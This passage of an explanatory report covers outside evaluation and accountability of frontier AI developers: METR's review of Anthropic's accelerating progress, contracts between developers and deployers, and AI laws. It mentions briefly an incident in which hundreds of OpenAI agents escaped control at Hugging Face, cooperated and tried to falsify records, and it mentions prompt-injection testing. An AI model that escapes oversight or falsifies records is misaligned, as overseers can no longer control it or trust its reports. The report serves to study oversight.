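Much of the evidence came from unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR had data on three that finished training between July and October. Anthropic's most recent public estimate of the pace, in the system card for Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models, so someone with access only to released models would have underestimated the pace.

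METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough estimate that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it. In informal polls, employees had said that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight because employees had put little effort into them and because individual productivity is not the same as the pace of a whole company.

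METR's estimate compared the current pace of progress with the past, while Anthropic's August statement compared it with the pace Anthropic would manage without AI. Suppose the pace has doubled from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase. Without AI the pace would be 1.2, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2), which is less than double. METR's headline estimate therefore does not by itself refute Anthropic's statement, and METR's judgement that the report understated the acceleration depends on internal evidence that readers cannot check.

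The estimate also has weaknesses that METR acknowledged. The index measures tasks that are easy to score, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow. Progress could speed up further as AI takes over more of the research.

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information in it. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic removed the analysis of what might slow progress, such as a shortage of data or computing power. Readers learn that METR saw no major obstacle in the next 12 months and was not confident because its view had changed several times, but they cannot follow its reasoning. METR could say only what kinds of access it had, that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended on them.

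The finding bears on Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which has a threshold for dramatically faster progress caused by AI. Cotra wrote that, from her reading of the policy and her colleagues' report, Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market flotation that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, rather than what it had observed in current ones.

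The sequence of events does not show that METR forced the admission. Anthropic had already said in an earlier version of the filing, which became public on 2 November, that it might be about to meet the threshold. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cited its own estimates and expectations of future models. A company preparing to sell shares also has a legal reason to disclose such things. But METR had spent almost three months discussing the data with the Anthropic researchers who knew most about measuring the acceleration, and may have influenced their thinking before either document appeared.

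The practical consequences are also unclear. According to the 2 November filing, Anthropic was considering changes to its policy to keep humans in charge of developing its models. On the day METR published, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement, reproduced by ETV Bharat, that the company would soon release its own analysis and describe new safety and security measures. Outsiders could verify these plans only once Anthropic had carried them out.

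### Do evaluations mainly lend developers credibility?

Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, think that outside evaluation does more harm than good. They argue that finding a danger makes people safer only if someone then has to act, and they see no rule that stops a developer from releasing a model that an evaluator considers dangerous. They point out that Apollo Research, in its own published account of how its work would help, assumed that regulations would require both outside audits and action on worrying results.

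Critics also object that evaluation puts the burden of proof on outsiders. Because leading AI scientists have warned that the technology could cause human extinction, the critics argue that developers should have to prove a project safe before continuing, as drug companies must with a new medicine. Testing models one by one instead lets the developer continue until an outsider proves that a particular model is dangerous. Evaluators are badly placed to do this because they depend on the developer for access and often come from the same small social circle.

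On this view, the developer gets free testing and a reputation for openness while still making every decision itself. The public may also take the evaluators' involvement, and their silence about extinction, as a sign that the situation is under control. Evaluation also takes money and talented people that could otherwise go to campaigning for binding laws. According to METR's *Updates*, METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026.

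Defenders reply that lawmakers cannot require a test that nobody knows how to run. If competent evaluators already exist, a legislature only has to make their work compulsory, which is easier than creating a regulator from nothing. They add that frontier AI laws have begun to appear and that evaluators helped make them workable. Evaluators also give legislators evidence. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified to the US Senate about the Hugging Face break-in in September 2026.

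METR defends cooperation on the grounds that it wants companies to keep sharing information about serious incidents, which they are free to stop doing. This strategy is reasonable while access is voluntary, but it partly supports the critics' point about dependence.

The two sides disagree most about whether voluntary evaluation makes binding rules more or less likely. Nobody has measured this, and it is hard to know what METR's donors would otherwise have funded. The four cases provide evidence only on the narrower claim that evaluators give developers credibility without changing what developers do.

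ChatGPT Agent is the best evidence against that claim, because outside testers found flaws and OpenAI fixed them. OpenAI also used the episode as publicity. In its announcement, it listed increased adoption of AI among the benefits of the collaboration and said that outside analysis builds trust. The publicity was fair in that the safeguards had improved, but it would mislead a customer who took "government testers found flaws that we fixed" to mean that the product was safe.

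The February review gives the critics more support. METR found the evidence for Anthropic's main claim inadequate, yet its summary table marked the claim "Agree". Anthropic could truthfully tell a journalist that an independent evaluator agreed the risk was very low, and few readers would look up the reasons. In METR's favour, it put its criticism at the top of a document that Anthropic could have suppressed.

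The Hugging Face report is more mixed. It called the exercise an excellent precedent, although the terms kept the investigators away from the repairs. That praise was generous, given that OpenAI had just lost control of hundreds of agents. But the report also disclosed much that embarrassed OpenAI, including the scale of the agents' cooperation and their attempts to falsify records, which a pure publicity exercise would have left out.

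METR's acceleration assessment contradicted a risk report published by its client, Anthropic, shortly before what could be the largest stock market flotation ever. This suggests independence, but the finding did not clearly harm Anthropic's commercial interests, because some investors may welcome news that the company is improving its products twice as fast as before. A finding that a profitable product was too dangerous to sell would be a stricter test of METR's independence.

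Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can request an external review of a risk report without waiting for management to offer one. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* noted that the Trust had not done so for the August report. METR did review parts of that report, but under terms it had negotiated with the company.

### Has an outside finding stopped a release?

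None of the four cases shows an outside finding stopping or delaying a model's release. The timing of the reviews and what they examined made this unlikely. CAISI attacked a product that people were already using. METR completed its February review months after Opus 4.6 was released, and the review did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had by then. The Hugging Face investigators examined an accident during internal testing, and the acceleration assessment covered how quickly models were improving, not whether Anthropic should release the next one.

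UK AISI had the best opportunity to cause a delay, because it was testing safeguards in the months before ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 came out. OpenAI fixed problems during the testing and released both products that summer. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI would have postponed either one if the fixes had failed. A company can also delay a launch privately, or fix a problem early because it expects testers to find it, so some of the evaluators' influence may never be visible.

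Outside findings have had more effect if we count decisions that changed after a challenge, as Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer, than if we count cancelled launches. OpenAI changed its filters, enforcement and product settings. METR's questions also led OpenAI to hand over more evidence, and METR expected its review to lead Anthropic to correct two statements. These changes cost the companies fairly little. There is no comparable example of a developer accepting a large cost, such as a lost quarter of sales, because an outsider advised it to.

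If a developer said in advance which test result would delay a release, outsiders could check whether it was willing to accept the delay. Suppose that Larkfield, the invented developer, publicly promises to postpone its next model if more than 5 of the Tern Institute's 100 attacks succeed. Tern again succeeds 12 times. Larkfield must then either delay the release while it repairs the filter and Tern retests it, or break its promise. Without the promise, it could release the model on schedule and say that 12 successful attacks were acceptable.

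## What do developers and deployers owe each other?

Outside evaluators mostly examine models at the companies that built them, but much of the harm happens later, in products the developer did not design. In an invented example, a software company called Wardnote uses a model from the developer Larkfield to build a tool that summarises patients' records, and a hospital gives the tool to its doctors. Wardnote and the hospital are therefore both deployers. Larkfield then updates the model to give shorter answers, and the tool starts to leave drug allergies out of some summaries.

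Larkfield, Wardnote and the hospital can explain the failure only by combining what they know. Larkfield knows that it changed the model, but not that doctors rely on the model for allergies. Wardnote knows what instructions its tool sends to the model, but can't observe how Larkfield trains it or what happens on the hospital's wards. The hospital knows which patients have allergies, but is unaware that the model has changed.

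Anthropic had a similar problem in August and September 2025, when three infrastructure faults made some of Claude's answers worse. The company wrote in its own account that its tests had missed the decline users were reporting. Only Anthropic could find the cause, but its privacy controls limited engineers' access to the user conversations that contained the evidence.

### The problem of many hands

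In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome that many officials contributed to. It arises in AI because each company in the supply chain can blame another. The hospital can say it bought the tool from specialists. Wardnote can say its own code did not change, and Larkfield can say it told customers to test updates and have a person check medical summaries. All of this may be true, but the patient still has nobody who will answer for the whole failure.

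Grote, Parker and Crowston, in *Taming Artificial Intelligence*, argue that risk falls when the people who must answer for an outcome also have control over it. They define control as understanding what a system is doing, being able to predict what it will do next and being able to influence it. Things go wrong if someone is accountable without having control, or has control without being accountable. One of these problems can cause the other when whoever has control passes accountability to someone who lacks it.

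Larkfield's instruction that a doctor must check every summary could have this effect. In *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026) give the example of a therapist who oversees several chatbots and takes over when one produces an answer on a list of warning signs. The therapist gets the blame for failures but has little power to prevent them. Percy and d'Avila Garcez compare finding errors in fluent AI text to looking for discoloured pixels in a photograph. A missing allergy is even harder to spot, because a doctor can find it only by reading the record the summary was meant to replace.

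*Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) cites a June 2026 IBM survey in which two-thirds of chief information and technology officers said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. IBM sells AI governance software, so it has an interest in the finding, but the complaint is plausible. Percy and d'Avila Garcez note that developers revise frontier models without publishing schedules in advance, and that the developers themselves only weakly understand the models' new abilities and limitations.

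### What each side needs to know

A deployer needs to know what the model does badly, how it scored on relevant tests, under what conditions, and what is about to change. It also needs to hear about failures elsewhere. If another hospital's tool left out allergies last month, Larkfield may be the only company that knows about both cases.

The developer needs reports of failures, with examples that its engineers can reproduce. Privacy law may stop the hospital from sending real records, but Wardnote could write an artificial record that reproduces the fault. The developer also needs to know what customers use the model for, since it cannot warn hospitals about a weakness in medical summaries without knowing which customers serve them. Deployers should report their own changes too. If Wardnote had rewritten its instructions to the model on the same Monday and not told Larkfield, Larkfield could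 spend weeks looking for the fault in the wrong place.

Each organisation also needs a named person with the power to stop the system. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from an industry coalition on AI security, gives an example for AI agents in which senior operations staff can pause an agent that breaks a policy, an incident commander can halt it within seconds of a safety violation, and executives can order an emergency shutdown. At the hospital, the duty pharmacist might be authorised to switch off the summaries overnight without first finding the head of IT. Larkfield would need an engineer on call who could restore the previous version. The hospital would also need a way of working without the tool, because switching it off could otherwise be as dangerous as leaving it on.

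### Who is responsible for what?

CoSAI tries to solve the problem of many hands by dividing an AI system into components and making exactly one party accountable for each. It sorts the components into five layers: the business that uses the system, the information it handles, the application, the computing platform and the model.

For example, an attacker might trick a customer-service chatbot into revealing personal data. The model's developer would be responsible for how easily the model could be tricked and for documenting known weaknesses. The cloud company would be responsible for keeping customers' systems separate, and the application's developer for restricting what the chatbot could access. The organisation using the chatbot would be responsible for classifying its data and planning its response to incidents. CoSAI hopes this division will lead people to ask which controls failed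 and who must repair each one, rather than whose fault the leak was.

This works best when the fault lies in one component. In the hospital case, Larkfield's model gave shorter answers, as intended, and Wardnote's code worked as before, but the combination was dangerous. CoSAI makes an application's developer accountable for its safety systems, so testing the combination would probably fall to Wardnote. That makes sense because only Wardnote can easily run the new model with its own instructions. But Wardnote can test in time only if Larkfield warns it about the update.

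For the most autonomous agents, CoSAI also departs from its own rule and has the application's developer and the agent platform's supplier share accountability. The framework is voluntary, so a supplier that rejects its assigned role faces no penalty unless a contract provides one.

Grote and colleagues expect any fixed division of responsibility to go out of date, because AI systems can change as people use them. They want developers and users to keep renegotiating who controls what throughout a system's life, sharing information and considering each other's position. Their paper builds this theory from earlier research on organisations and does not test it. Negotiation also favours the stronger party, and a single hospital has little bargaining power against a frontier developer.

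Wang argues that when developers and deployers disagree, the deployer should have the final say on whether an AI system may take a particular action in its business, such as sending a file to an outside law firm or changing a live payment system. The developer doesn't know whether the law firm is an approved recipient, and it usually won't bear the consequences if the file goes to the wrong one. Wang accepts that developers should decide whether a model is safe to release, and that they may deserve an emergency veto over catastrophic uses, because they see dangerous abilities first.

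Wang compares the two approaches on six criteria and finds that giving authority to the deployer is better on five. He chose the criteria himself and uses the paper to promote his own scheme for approving and recording AI actions, so the score means little. His division of authority is still reasonable, but it would not have protected the hospital's patients. Doctors there had the final say over every prescription, but this did not help because nobody had told them the summaries had changed. A right to postpone Larkfield's update would have been more useful.

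### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act divides some of these duties, but its terms differ from those used so far. Under the Act, Larkfield is the "provider" of a model, Wardnote is the "provider" of an AI system, and only the hospital is a "deployer".

| Provision | Main duties | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 53 | Model developers give companies that build on their models up-to-date information about capabilities and limitations | Applies since August 2025 |
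| Article 55 | Developers of models with "systemic risk" assess and reduce that risk, secure the models and report serious incidents to regulators | Applies since August 2025 |
| Article 25 | Suppliers to high-risk systems agree in writing what information, technical access and help they will provide | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems appoint competent overseers, monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a risk and report serious incidents | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |

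Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine model developers that breach their duties, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires Larkfield to give Wardnote enough information for "a good understanding" of the model's capabilities and limitations, subject to the protection of trade secrets. Larkfield must keep this information up to date, but the article does not specify how much warning it must give before a change. Regulators can ask for the model's test results, but the article does not list them among the things Larkfield owes Wardnote. The article also gives the hospital no direct right to the information. If Wardnote thinks Larkfield has broken these rules, it can use the European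 Commission's *Complaints channel downstream providers using general purpose AI models*. This would give Wardnote a forum that can impose consequences, which few customers of AI companies have had.

The rules for high-risk systems would help the hospital more. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the hospital would have to appoint overseers with the training and authority to act, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If the hospital had reason to think the tool posed a risk even when used as instructed, it would have to stop using the tool and tell Wardnote and the authorities without undue delay. After a serious incident, it would have to tell Wardnote first, then the authorities.

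In July 2026 the EU amended the Act, postponing these rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and strengthening Article 25. Under the amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a company will have to disclose its AI system's known limitations and failure modes and provide access for testing if someone else turns that system into a high-risk one. The company can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may do so. That exemption does not cover the separate duty to make a written agreement, so a developer that supplies a model for a high-risk system will still have to agree in writing what help it will give. The amendments also add fines for breaking either duty.

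It is uncertain whether Wardnote's tool would count as high-risk. Medical software generally does if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment, or a safety component of one. Wardnote might argue that its tool only saves doctors time, and under the amended Act, AI used solely for assistance unrelated to safety is not a safety component. But AI whose failure would endanger health is one, and a missing allergy could plainly endanger health.

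Even if the tool is high-risk as a medical device, the rules will not apply to it until August 2028. A tool already on the market by then will be exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. It is unclear whether an update to Wardnote's underlying model would count as a significant design change. If it did not, the tool could stay exempt even after the kind of update that made it dangerous.

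### What contracts do in practice

For most products, what developers and deployers owe each other therefore still depends mainly on their contract. Developers' standard terms for business customers commonly limit their liability to what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. Suppose Wardnote pays Larkfield $50,000 a year, and an update has a 20 per cent chance of causing $3 million of harm in hospitals. A $100,000 test of medical summaries would reveal the fault. The expected harm is $600,000, so the test is worth running. But Larkfield would pay at most $50,000, or $10,000 on average, so the contract gives it little reason to run the test.

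The cap also has a legitimate purpose. Larkfield has thousands of customers, cannot see what most of them do with its model, and charges Wardnote far too little to insure every hospital that Wardnote serves. Without a cap, it might refuse medical customers or charge prices that only the largest could pay. Larkfield also cares about its reputation, but its reputation will suffer only if people trace the harm to its update.

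An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's costs if someone sues that party. Developers often indemnify business customers against claims that the model's output infringes copyright. Customers often indemnify developers for harm caused by the customer's own product, so Wardnote might have to pay Larkfield's legal costs if a patient sued them both.

Contracts usually provide for better notice of a model's retirement than of changes in its behavior. Many developers let customers choose a dated version that stays the same until the developer retires it, typically with weeks or months of notice. Customers that ask for the latest version get each update automatically. A dated version would have protected Wardnote for a while, but once the developer retired that version, Wardnote would have had to switch to a new one and test it. Developers can also change the filters and computing systems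 around a model without changing the model itself, as in Anthropic's 2025 faults.

Some customers negotiate audit rights, which let them or their representatives inspect the supplier. Since January 2025, EU law has required banks and other financial firms to obtain such rights from technology suppliers that support critical functions. A small software company usually has to rely on a certificate showing that an auditor has checked the developer's information security. The certificate provides almost no information about whether the model can do a particular task, such as summarising a medical record.

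Developers' terms also commonly forbid customers to reverse-engineer a model or bypass its safeguards. These bans protect trade secrets and deter abuse, but a customer that attacks its own product to find weaknesses may break them. Wardnote could count missing allergies without risking a breach, but it would be wise to get written permission before testing whether text hidden in a patient's letter could hijack the model.

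A contract can make the claims in a developer's documents binding. Percy and d'Avila Garcez suggest that developers supply test results and safety guarantees that independent auditors check and customers can rely on by contract. But standard terms tend to disclaim any promise that the output will be accurate.

### The missing allergies under a typical contract

Suppose the hospital produces 400 summaries a day, 100 of them for patients with drug allergies. Before the update, the tool always listed the allergies. Now it omits them from three of those 100 summaries each day. After 20 days it has made 60 omissions, spread among 60 doctors. Most do no harm, because the doctor already knows the patient or prescribes an unrelated drug. A doctor who notices an omission has probably seen only one, so they correct it and move on. Then a doctor prescribes amoxicillin to a patient who is allergic to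 penicillin. The patient has a severe reaction but survives.

The hospital could have noticed on the first day by automatically comparing each summary with the allergy list in the patient's record, but it had assumed Wardnote was doing that. Wardnote had tested the tool before launch and did not know the model had since changed. Larkfield had tested the update on general writing tasks, where people preferred the shorter answers.

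The hospital tells Wardnote's helpdesk. Wardnote spends a week checking its own code before it contacts Larkfield, which replies that the model is working as intended. The contracts don't require either company to warn the other hospitals that use the tool, so those hospitals keep using it.

Wardnote could repair the tool in an afternoon by copying the allergy list straight from the record, so that the model can't leave it out. It could also go back to the previous version of the model if Larkfield still offers it. Larkfield could correct the model, but this would take longer and might create new faults. The hospital can only switch the tool off, and nobody on the ward has the authority to do so.

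The patient looks to the hospital for an explanation. In England, for instance, hospitals have a legal duty to tell patients when a safety incident has seriously harmed them. Courts are also unlikely to let an organisation blame its software. CoSAI cites a Canadian case in which an airline had to pay a customer $812.02 after its chatbot misstated its policy on bereavement fares. The hospital can apologise and pay compensation, but it cannot explain why the allergy disappeared, because neither supplier has to tell it. The hospital then tries to recover the compensation from Wardnote, which can recover no more than $50,000 from Larkfield. If they settle in secret, other hospitals may never learn the cause.

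### The same update under a learning arrangement

Suppose instead that Wardnote has told Larkfield that hospitals use its product. In return, Larkfield has agreed to give Wardnote two weeks' access to each new version before switching to it, with a note on what has changed and the results of a test on medical summaries. In the note for this update, Larkfield warns that the model's answers are a third shorter and leave out details more often.

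Wardnote runs the new version on 100 artificial records that contain allergies. If the model omits allergies 3 per cent of the time, the chance of seeing at least one omission is about 95 per cent (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). Wardnote finds three omissions, stays on the old version and sends Larkfield the records. Larkfield adds them to its own tests and warns its other medical customers, and no patient is harmed.

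Wardnote's test still had a 5 per cent chance of missing the fault. If it did, the hospital's daily comparison of summaries with allergy lists would probably show about three omissions on the first day. The duty pharmacist would switch off the summaries and alert both companies, and doctors would go back to reading the records. Larkfield's on-call engineer would restore the old version for medical customers that evening. Wardnote would tell every hospital that uses the tool and start copying allergy lists directly. If a patient had already had a reaction, the hospital would still answer to them, but both suppliers have promised to give the hospital a written explanation that it can share with the patient.

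The contract also needs to make this cooperation worth the cost. It could keep Larkfield's cap at $50,000 but raise it to $1 million for harm from an update that Larkfield did not test or announce. With a 20 per cent chance of serious harm, skipping the $100,000 test would then cost Larkfield $200,000 on average instead of $10,000. Wardnote could face a similar increase if it ignored a warning. Neither company should pay more for reporting a fault promptly, since that would give it a reason to keep quiet.

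Larkfield could not afford to make these arrangements for every customer, because it would have to keep old versions running on computing power it could otherwise sell and answer many more questions. It could limit the scheme to customers that register a use where mistakes can injure people. Some updates cannot wait two weeks, such as a fix for a security flaw that attackers are already using. Larkfield would have to install those immediately and tell Wardnote the same day, and the hospital's daily check would then be the main protection for patients.

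Larkfield would also have to be selective about which changes it reports. If Wardnote received a notice for every trivial change, its staff might stop reading them and miss the one about shorter answers. A short note about changes that could affect medical summaries would be more useful than a complete list, but Larkfield can write it only if Wardnote has explained what doctors use the summaries for.

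## How can the public, legislators and courts hold developers answerable?

The patient in the allergy example has no contract with Wardnote or Larkfield, and most people a frontier model could harm are in the same position. They depend on what developers promise in public, what legislators require, and what regulators and courts can make a company hand over.

| Lever | Information it yields | Who can question the developer | Possible consequence | Position in December 2026 |
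|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own safety framework | Policies and risk reports | Anyone, but the developer need not reply | Damage to reputation | In use, with frequent revisions |
| White House accord | None that the public must receive | An outside auditor and a board committee | None specified | Signed in September 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Public frameworks and release reports; confidential incident reports | Attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
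| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors' methods and qualifications | A state agency, which questions auditors, not developers | Auditor loses its status | Enacted in September 2026, not yet operating |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | A new state office and the attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Mostly confidential reports to the European Commission | The Commission and experts it appoints | Fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover; withdrawal of a model | Fines possible since August 2026 |
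| Federal FRONTIER Act | Redacted audit reports | Licensed verifiers and the Commerce Department | Up to $1 million a day; emergency orders | A bill, not a law |
| State lawsuits | Internal documents and sworn testimony | The state's lawyers and a judge | Penalties or a court order | Pending against OpenAI |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiries | Documents and testimony, mostly confidential | Commission staff | A settlement, order or lawsuit | Under way |

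### Promises that a developer can rewrite

Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023. The framework sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with stricter safeguards than the last, and Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 and applied ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model might help a novice build a biological weapon. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argued that Anthropic had released the model without defining ASL-4 as promised.

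Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had changed how the levels worked in October 2024. It later added that its current policy did define the capabilities that would call for ASL-4. Obsolete acknowledged this but noted that the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", which test whether a model is getting close to the next level, and that the new policy lacked them. Anthropic had discussed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy but left it out of the main list of revisions.

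Anthropic also denied that it could change the policy at any time. A change requires a proposal from the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy, then approval from the board after it consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust. These steps make a hasty change less likely, but everyone involved has a role in Anthropic's own governance, and no regulator or customer can block the change.

Anthropic made a larger revision in February 2026. The 2023 policy had committed the company to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its safeguards, and the new policy dropped that unconditional commitment. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training while competitors continued would not help anyone. Rosenbacke and colleagues make a similar point: a company that pauses alone could lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer. The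 argument is serious, but Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and a promise to pause matters most when keeping it would put the company at a disadvantage.

### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 has the same weakness. President Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it sets out four layers of control:

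1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

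NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord contains no penalties and does not say who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. Trump called it "morally binding". Its text acknowledges that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

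AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical commentary, argues that the signatories already had all four layers and had publicly demanded stricter rules only weeks earlier. If Congress later turned the accord into law, smaller companies would have to build what the signatories already had. The warning about who writes the rules is fair, but a company of any size should probably have an internal safety team if it is training a model that could help with a biological weapon. The fourth layer could be the most useful to outsiders, because they will know which directors to ask if a company ignores an evaluator's finding.

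### State law makes the promises enforceable

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, including the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess its risks. A developer can rewrite its framework, but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. This requirement would have made Anthropic's 2025 change harder to miss, but would not have prevented it.

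Suppose Larkfield has promised in its framework to delay a release if more than 5 attacks succeed, and Tern again succeeds 12 times. A month's delay would cost Larkfield $20 million, while a single violation would cost it at most $1 million, so the fine alone is a poor deterrent. Larkfield could also lawfully raise the limit to 15 before the release and publish a justification. A law that punishes broken promises gives companies a reason to make vaguer ones, unless it also sets a minimum for what they must promise.

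A dispute in February 2026 showed how much the wording of a developer's safety framework matters. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. Fortune reported that OpenAI was confident it had complied. OpenAI read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model could also act autonomously for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project could make this accusation only because SB 53 had made the framework binding, but the attorney general alone can sue over a breach.

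SB 53's duty to report incidents also has a gap. The law counts losing control of a model as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so the only category that might have required OpenAI to report it is the one for models that deceive their developer in ways that show a greater risk of catastrophe.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended, largely follows SB 53. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. A specialist office may notice a misleading framework sooner than an attorney general who also handles other kinds of misconduct.

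### California regulates the auditors first

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. Under SB 813, a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" that have shown they can assess AI risks. AB 1405 requires auditors to register from January 2029 if they assess the controls that AI companies need to comply with state law. Auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years and cannot evaluate their own earlier work (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, 2026).

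Neither law makes a frontier developer hire an auditor. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states this explicitly, but it offers an indirect incentive. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit met the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer could therefore use a good audit to show that it took care. A California law signed the next day goes further and requires operators of companion chatbots to undergo independent child-safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* (2026).

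The rules on independence are lenient. An IVO can accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, if the fee does not depend on the result. An early version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The enacted version only forbids them to seek or accept such a job while working on the audit (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued an executive order that brought some of their deadlines forward by about a year. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that he also gave a group of experts two months to recommend stronger rules. He asked them to consider making developers host an IVO on site, having IVOs verify the safety documents that developers file, requiring an emergency shutoff that an IVO regularly checks for effectiveness, and counting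 incidents like the Hugging Face break-in as critical safety incidents. If California adopted the on-site requirement, access like METR's to Anthropic would no longer depend on the developer's invitation.

### The European code

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models that pose systemic risks. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed, or if they cannot find a suitable evaluator after an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. The second exemption is realistic while there are so few evaluators, but a developer could too easily qualify for it by offering terms that evaluators are unlikely to accept.

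Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A company that refuses must still comply with the EU AI Act and show by other means that it does. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, demand access to it, including its source code, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. These powers are much stronger than California's or New York's. But the Commission receives most of the developers' safety reports in confidence, so the public depends on it to scrutinise them properly.

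### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The most detailed American proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It would require two outside checks. Developers that spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had revenues above $50 million would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. Those that spent at least $10 billion and had revenues above $5 billion would also need a federally licensed independent verification organization (IVO) to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. This second check is meant to expose weak frameworks, since a developer could pass the audit by following one.

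The second check has a timetable that gives the debating phase of accountability legal force:

- At least every six months, the IVO sends its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot suppress it.
- Within 14 days, the developer explains in writing what it will do about each recommendation.
- Within another seven days, the IVO states whether that response is adequate.
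- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the department the IVO's opinion and publishes a redacted version of the report.

The IVO could demand unredacted records and interviews with staff. Federal or participating state officials who thought a redaction too broad could ask the department to compare it with the original. Voluntary agreements lack a neutral party to make that check. An IVO that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use for an initial period of up to 45 days, with fines of up to $10 million a day for disobeying the order.

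The bill is weaker when a danger is serious but not imminent. It sets no explicit penalty for leaving a weakness unrepaired, although the department could write rules on when repairs are required. For this reason, Fathom (2026), which supports the bill, wants the government to be able to act earlier.

Developers would still choose and pay their IVO. The main safeguard is that the department would have to revoke an IVO's licence if the IVO lost its independence, or if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected and it had not warned of the problem. Victims could sue an IVO only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. This limit would protect a small non-profit from claims it could not pay, but would also give IVOs less reason to be careful.

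The bill would also block state rules on the same subjects, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill, perhaps without Obernolte, to override only weaker state laws and require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. CBS News reports in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* that OpenAI supports compulsory audits but has not endorsed the whole bill.

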